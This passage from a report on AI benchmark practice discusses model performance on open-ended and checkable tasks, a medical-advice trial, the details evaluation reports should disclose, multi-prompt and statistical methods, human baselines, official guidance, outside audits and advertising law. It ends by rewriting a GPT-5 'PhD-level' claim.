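Whether models succeed at most tasks can also depend on whether the user wants a usable first draft or excellent work. An MIT study of late-2025 models, reported by Fortune (2026), graded work on a scale where 7 meant minimally sufficient and 9 meant superior. The models reached a 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching a 9 never exceeded 50%, however long the task.

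In scientific research, models do well at following a method and less well at deciding what to try. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. This is a demanding comparison, because the human technique had succeeded and most ideas that researchers try don't end up in a paper. An agent might do better against a typical week of human research.

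A study of 900 AI agents in 35 simulated laboratories found that their research was rigorous but less novel than human work and still needed human guidance, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026).

Novelty is hard to grade, even for experts. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate research ideas that language models had generated from their papers. The 6,749 who took part preferred ideas that resembled their own, and they valued an idea's chance of being true more than its novelty. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist) without being asked, though people sometimes do. Only a small minority of those invited replied, and they may have had stronger opinions about AI than the rest.

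Evans also found that automated graders, including leading language models, agreed only weakly with the scientists, so an evaluator can't simply replace the experts with another model to make such tests cheaper.

### When people rely on the answers

In Epoch AI's tests, specialists wrote the instructions and judged the results. Ordinary users have to decide what to tell a model and whether to believe its answer, often on a subject they don't know well.

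*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026 by Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford, describes a randomized trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and participants imagined having the symptoms. They had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

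| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge, at least about conditions, but participants didn't benefit from much of it. They often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion when a model gave several. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

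Suppose users mention the crucial symptoms 70% of the time, the model then suggests the right condition 70% of the time, and users accept that suggestion 70% of the time. Only 34% of users (0.7³) would end up with the right answer. A benchmark that gives the model the full case would not test the two steps that depend on the user. Bean and colleagues also tried having a language model play the patient, which is cheaper than recruiting people, but the results did not predict what happened with human participants.

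The participants were not really ill. Someone in pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The age of the models is a bigger obstacle to applying the results today. GPT-4o was 21 months old when the trial appeared, and all three models belong to an earlier generation. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms before answering, which would help with the most common failure. If it instead scored higher on the full cases without asking more questions, users might gain very little.

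There is some evidence that people benefit when models improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People with Fable 5 reached in about 4.4 hours the results that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

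Participants in this technical task could measure their success by timing the program after every change, whereas someone with a headache has no similar way to test a chatbot's diagnosis. METR also compared two models with each other, not with working unaided. The experiment shows that a better model can help people who can check its work, but it doesn't show whether the Oxford result would hold with a current model, let alone with the smaller models free users get.

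### Checkable and open-ended tasks

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The evidence for a gap is strong. Within two months, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the best models still couldn't produce a research report that Epoch AI would accept from an employee.

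One likely cause is that when a task can be checked automatically, developers can train a model on it by letting the model make many attempts and rewarding the ones that pass. A check also helps while the model is working. In MirrorCode, a programming test, the model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original any number of times and compare the outputs. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, who developed the test, says that models can keep working for many times the length of their context window because they can measure their progress. They rebuilt one program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

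MirrorCode tasks are also unusually well specified, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from automatic checks and how much from clear instructions. Epoch AI's graphic design task had neither an automatic check nor a complete description of what a good chart looks like. An experiment could separate these effects by giving models the same task with and without detailed instructions, and with and without a way to test their work.

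The gap may be growing, but that is less certain. The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete projects from freelance websites, supports the idea. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard in late 2025, and the figure was still under 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Scores on many automatically graded tests rose much faster over those months. But the mid-2026 figure predates the autumn's models, and Epoch AI's results suggest the gap may not be growing. A researcher there tried to automate his own job in February 2026, and AI failed every task. By November, Fable 5.2 was meeting 82% of the requirements on a broader set of tasks. The tasks and scoring were different, so the results don't measure progress precisely, but they suggest there was some.

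Whether the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing can also depend on how it is measured. Suppose success on checkable tasks rises from 50% to 90%, while success on open-ended tasks rises from 5% to 40%. The gap grows from 45 to 50 percentage points. But if we compare odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the gap narrows, because the odds improve 9-fold on checkable tasks and almost 13-fold on open-ended ones. Once scores on checkable tasks approach 100%, as they have on GPQA Diamond, the gap in percentage points can hardly grow on those tests. Showing that it is still growing would require harder checkable tasks and a stable set of open-ended ones, graded the same way over several generations of models.

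The Oxford trial was partly like an exam and partly like an open-ended task. Doctors had agreed on an answer for each scenario, so the researchers could grade the models as easily as on an exam. The participants didn't have those answers, so for them the task was open-ended.

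## Evaluation and reporting practices that would fix the problem

A company that publishes a benchmark score could also publish the model's name, the prompt and the settings with almost no extra work, because it needs them to run the test. Readers could then see which configuration produced the score, and outsiders could repeat the test, although the score itself would be no more accurate.

### What a report should list

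The table pairs each item that a report should include with a case where it changed a score or the meaning of one.

| Item to report | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Snapshot and test date | Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4 Maverick came from a version it never released. |
| Host | GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and under 40% with others. |
| Template and system prompt | Quotation marks around the question cut Llama 3.1 8B's score by 22 points. |
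| Temperature | In Miller's example, a model averages 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at zero. |
| Reasoning effort | With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. |
| Tools and harness | At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% with one official harness and 99.9% with the other. |
| Attempts and pass rule | A model with a 60% chance on every question scores 8% or 99% over five attempts, depending on the rule. |
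| Exclusions | Claude Opus 4.7's gap between two harnesses was 28 points without the failed requests and 14 with them. |
| Cost | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791. |

Official guidance covers most of this list. *Best Practice* (2026), written jointly by institutes from nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators record the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. It also recommends keeping complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs. Evaluators can use these logs to find refusals and correct answers in the wrong format, which an average can hide.

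Published logs contain the test questions and can end up in the next model's training data. Epoch AI publishes models' replies for most of the tests it runs, but visitors have to solve a puzzle to keep out programs that collect web pages.

Evaluators who try several prompts or settings should also report the ones they rejected, and should measure the final score on questions they did not use for tuning. The Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions for scoring. With 50 questions, a model at 85% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so splitting the set could introduce more error than it prevents. An evaluator could instead tune on the 250 GPQA questions outside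 Diamond.

A report can disclose every detail of a test that is still unfair, such as one whose harness handicaps some models. The Network handles this by treating how models are graded separately from how they are run. Evaluators should always grade models by the same standard, but whether the prompts and settings must also match depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize follows the same logic by publishing a score from each kind of harness, which requires a second run.

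The Network also advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean the host is faulty. This is sensible, but it can introduce a bias, because an evaluator who looks for faults only when a score falls below the developer's will correct errors that reduce the score and leave those that raise it.

### Testing with many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, proposed testing every model with many equivalent instructions so that its score wouldn't depend on one template. They had GPT-3.5 reword the instructions for 25 tasks in about 200 ways each, checked the results by hand and tried them on up to 16 open models. On one task, the same model ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by an average of 28% and raised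 that of a larger Flan-T5 model by 46%.

They argue that the right summary depends on who needs it. A company that will use one fixed prompt in its product can compare models by their best scores. Someone who wants to know how robust a model is needs the average or spread of its scores. On one benchmark, models based on Meta's LLaMA matched a rival family when each model was given the instructions that suited it best, but fell behind on average because they did poorly with many wordings.

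In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest reporting percentiles of a model's scores across prompt templates. The median shows typical performance. The 95th percentile is roughly what a skilled prompt writer could get, and the 5th is what a customer with no knowledge of prompts might get. Whether a promise to every user, such as Altman's, holds depends on the low end of this range, but a launch table is more likely to show the high end.

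Running 100 templates in full costs 100 times as much as running one. Maia Polo and colleagues reduce this with a method called PromptEval, which tries each template on only some of the questions and predicts the rest. Its basic formula comes from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ measures how well a template works and β measures how hard a question is. With θ = 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance with β = 2. Because the replies to all the templates help estimate how hard each question is, a template doesn't look bad just because it was tested on hard questions. On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the spread across 100 templates using as many replies as two ordinary runs need.

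That saving depends on the size of the test. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so two full runs' worth of replies is enough to test each of the 100 templates on about 280 questions. On GPQA Diamond, each template would be tested on only about four, which is too few to tell a good template from a bad one. The basic formula also gives each template a single value of θ for all questions, so it can't represent a prompt that helps on one question and hurts on another, as polite and commanding prompts did with GPT-4o.

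For a small test, the evaluator can instead pick a template at random for each question and run the test once. This takes no more computation than using one template throughout, and the result estimates the average score over all the templates. This method doesn't measure how much scores vary between templates, but it stops a developer from gaining anything by searching for the single best one.

A fair objection to some multi-prompt tests is that they use text nobody would write. Romanou and colleagues checked that their altered questions still made sense, but a question that makes sense can still be unusual. A worst-case score is useful only if it comes from wordings that people use. Evaluators could collect these wordings from real users, or at least compare artificial ones with them. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen made that comparison for their embedding models and found that prompts written by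 people and by language models gave broadly similar scores.

The cost also depends on the task. Romanou and colleagues needed only about 300 hours on a single graphics chip for all their runs with open-weight models. Repeating Astra's cheapest ARC-AGI-3 run with 20 prompts would cost almost $350,000. The choice among sensible prompt templates seems to make little difference to strong reasoning models' scores on tests like GPQA Diamond, so money for testing those models is probably better spent on something other than varying the template.

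### More questions or more repeats

To reduce the effect of chance, an evaluator with a fixed budget can ask more questions or ask the same ones more often. If new questions are free, adding questions is always better than repeating them. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking 990 questions once each gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, while asking 198 questions five times each gives 4.8 points for the same number of replies.

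Good questions are not free, however. Let c_Q be the cost of preparing one question and c_R the cost of one reply. As before, V_Q is the variance between questions and V_A the variance within them. For a given budget, the margin is smallest when the number of replies per question is about

K = √((V_A / V_Q) × (c_Q / c_R))

In Miller's example, V_A is twice V_Q. If writing and checking a question costs as much as 50 replies, the best number of replies per question is √(2 × 50), or 10. If the question costs half as much as a reply, as it might when an agent works for hours on each task, the best number is 1.

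Even then, running some questions twice is worthwhile, because a single run can't show whether a model is consistent. V_A is half the share of questions on which two runs give different results. If two runs of GPQA Diamond differ on 20% of the questions, V_A is 0.1, and the evaluator can work out how much further repeats would help. Once repeats stop helping, the rest of the budget should go to a different test.

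Evaluators can also concentrate repeated runs on the prompts where the result is still in doubt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that does this by choosing each new run based on the results so far. The risk is that other prompts get too few runs. On GAIA, after as many runs as there were tasks, the method had tried only 67% of the tasks, and its estimates for the rest came entirely from its starting assumptions. After twice as many runs, it had tried them all.

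Better statistical methods can also extract more information from existing results. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates the sources of variation. NIST applied the method to 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond and two other tests, and says it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

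### What the test is supposed to measure

None of this shows that a test measures expertise. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers address this. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark. A team of 29 specialists answered 21 questions about each paper.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was supposed to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed it did.

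Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

- define the ability and its limits;
- keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score;
- choose questions that represent the whole task;
- explain the weaknesses of any reused material;
- check for contamination and hold some questions back;
- report uncertainty;
- study the mistakes that models make;
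- justify the link between the test and the ability.

A company that wanted to use GPQA Diamond as evidence of PhD-level science would have trouble showing that the test represents the problems scientists work on, because its questions were selected to require specialist knowledge. Studying a model's mistakes would take little effort and be informative. A few wrong answers caused by misreading simple questions would be more worrying than a few on the hardest physics questions.

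Bean and colleagues apply their review's checklist to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school math, but want more clarity when people treat it as a test of general logical reasoning. Calling a model "PhD-level" because of its GPQA score extrapolates at least as far.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only academic papers up to 2024. It excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which now make up much of the results table at a typical model launch. GPQA appeared at a conference outside the six in the review.

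### Comparing models with people

Only 32% of the benchmarks in the review included a human baseline, although a claim of "PhD-level" ability means nothing without one. The Network recommends statistically robust baselines. In 2025, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims of "super-human" performance. They published a checklist for reporting human baselines.

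A useful human baseline includes details of who took the test, how the evaluator recruited and paid them, how long they had, what tools they could use and whether they answered only questions in their own field. People and models should also get the same questions under the same scoring rules. ARC Prize's human testing comes fairly close to meeting these standards.

Human scores need a margin of error too. OpenAI's 2024 claim that o1 exceeded PhD-level accuracy rested on a score of 77.3%, against 69.7% for the experts it recruited. If the scores are treated as two separate samples of 198 answers, the margin of error on the 7.6-point difference is about 8.6 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Comparing the scores question by question would probably narrow that margin, and differences between the experts would widen it, so the lead was less secure than it looked. Later models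 lead by more than this margin.

Good baselines are expensive because experts are expensive to hire. One organization could measure a baseline properly for everyone to use, so that evaluators don't have to go without one.

### Official guidance and compliance

NIST opened a draft of its guidance on benchmark testing for comment on 30 January 2026. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it. Comments closed on 31 March, but in July the Network's guidance, which builds on NIST's, still linked to the initial draft.

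The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the Network's first document after a meeting in Seoul. The document is deliberately narrow. It does not cover agents, studies of how people use AI, the expert judgment needed to decide whether a system works at a professional level, or the interpretation of results. It therefore gives no guidance on whether results support a claim like "PhD-level".

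Other drafts address some of these gaps. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a method for organizations to build tests around their own needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft, on uplift studies, which opened for comment on 24 November. These studies measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it, as the Oxford trial did.

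According to the Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results apply outside the test. No comparable requirement applies to a chemistry score in an advertisement.

Nobody appears to have checked systematically how closely developers follow any of this guidance. Disclosure has improved in places. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues noted that the reports on GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA did not include the instructions used in testing, but Google has since published a separate methods document with its Gemini models.

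Disclosure alone doesn't make scores comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported changes in how they ran SWE-bench Verified, but in notes that few readers of a bar chart will have looked up. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and later models on all of them. It averaged 25 runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and five for Opus 4.7. From o3-mini onward, OpenAI left out 23 problems. A model that solves 80% of the remaining 477 would solve only 76.3% of the full set if it failed all 23 of the others.

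### Tests run by outsiders

One proposal is for outside auditors to run the benchmarks that companies report at launch. A company would give the auditors access to the model at least a week before release. They would run every benchmark in the announcement by a standard method, as well as with the company's own harness if it wanted, and would commit to publishing the results. Several funders would pay for the auditors so that no single company could control them. Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test program for new cars, offers a precedent. It is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars.

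The auditors would still have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company released, because the tested and released versions of Llama 4 Maverick and o3 differed. They would also need to run each test enough times to get margins of error small enough to be useful, while under pressure to meet a launch date.

Outside testing might change little for GPQA Diamond, since Epoch AI's results generally agreed with the companies' own. It would probably matter more for agents, where the harness can change a score by tens of points. An auditor who ran every benchmark a company had announced would also stop the company from leaving out bad results. But confirming that a model scored 96% would not show that it has PhD-level ability.

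Secret questions prevent developers from training on the test. NIST began a testing program based on this principle in summer 2026. The program's first tests cover image analysis, according to Bordoloi (2026) in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, so they have little bearing on claims about PhD-level reasoning. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary and that NIST has warned against reading too much into early results from so few tasks.

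Secrecy about methods is harder to defend. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Keeping metrics secret prevents companies from tuning models to them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the results. Keeping the questions private and making the methods public avoids most of this conflict. If the methods include a large pool of templates, a developer can still tune its model to work well with all of them, but that would also make the model more robust for users.

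### Hardt's case for repairing benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he defends them by arguing that model rankings often carry over from one test to another even though the scores don't. Models that did better on ImageNet, the photo collection behind much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s, generally did better on other image collections too, even one that researchers had designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible.

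Language models have weakened this pattern. Zhang (2026) reports that across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50% by chance.

Hardt's explanation is that some models have seen far more material like the test than others during their training on web text. His remedy is to give every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, the rankings from different benchmarks agreed more closely.

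This costs more than an ordinary test, and outsiders can do it only if the developer allows further training. It also measures a model's potential rather than what customers get, so it is more useful for choosing a model to adapt than for choosing a chatbot.

Hardt is less hopeful about using language models as judges to reduce human grading. These models favor their own answers, and correcting for this still takes some human grades. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human grades needed. An evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 expert grades would still need at least 500.

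The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes benchmarks that show which of two models is better from those that certify how good a model is. Hardt's defense covers the first use. "PhD-level" is a claim about how good a model is, and even a perfectly accurate ranking would not settle it, because every model ranked could be below that level.

### Advertising law

Companies in the United States already need evidence for factual claims in their advertising, and regulators have applied this rule to AI. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance, and that the underlying model worked effectively only on academic writing. Its order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without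 reliable evidence. Workado advertised a narrow ability as a general one, a mistake similar to claiming ability in "anything" on the basis of three sciences.

In an earlier case, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which had called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such comparisons without evidence. Pieces Technologies sells AI summaries of patient records to hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed, in a 2024 settlement with Texas, to explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises.

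None of these cases involved a benchmark score for a general-purpose language model. A regulator would also have trouble challenging Altman's statement that using GPT-5 was like talking to an expert, because US law generally allows puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. OpenAI's claim that o1 beat PhDs on one benchmark was specific enough to check, and OpenAI had a test to support it. The law therefore gives a company without good evidence a reason to keep its claims vague.

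### One claim rewritten

The GPQA Diamond score that accompanied Altman's promise, 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, matches 175 correct answers out of 198, so it may come from a single run. The rewritten claim below marks as "not reported" whatever the launch announcement left out:

> GPT-5 pro correctly answered 88.4% of the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond when OpenAI ran it at high reasoning effort without tools. The margin of error is about 4.5 points if it answered each question once. OpenAI did not report the model snapshot, test date, prompt template, system prompt, temperature, number of attempts, exclusions or cost. The test covers only biology, physics and chemistry and includes no open-ended work.

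That wording is too long for most slides, but a much shorter headline could still be accurate, such as "GPT-5 pro outscores PhDs on a multiple-choice science test."
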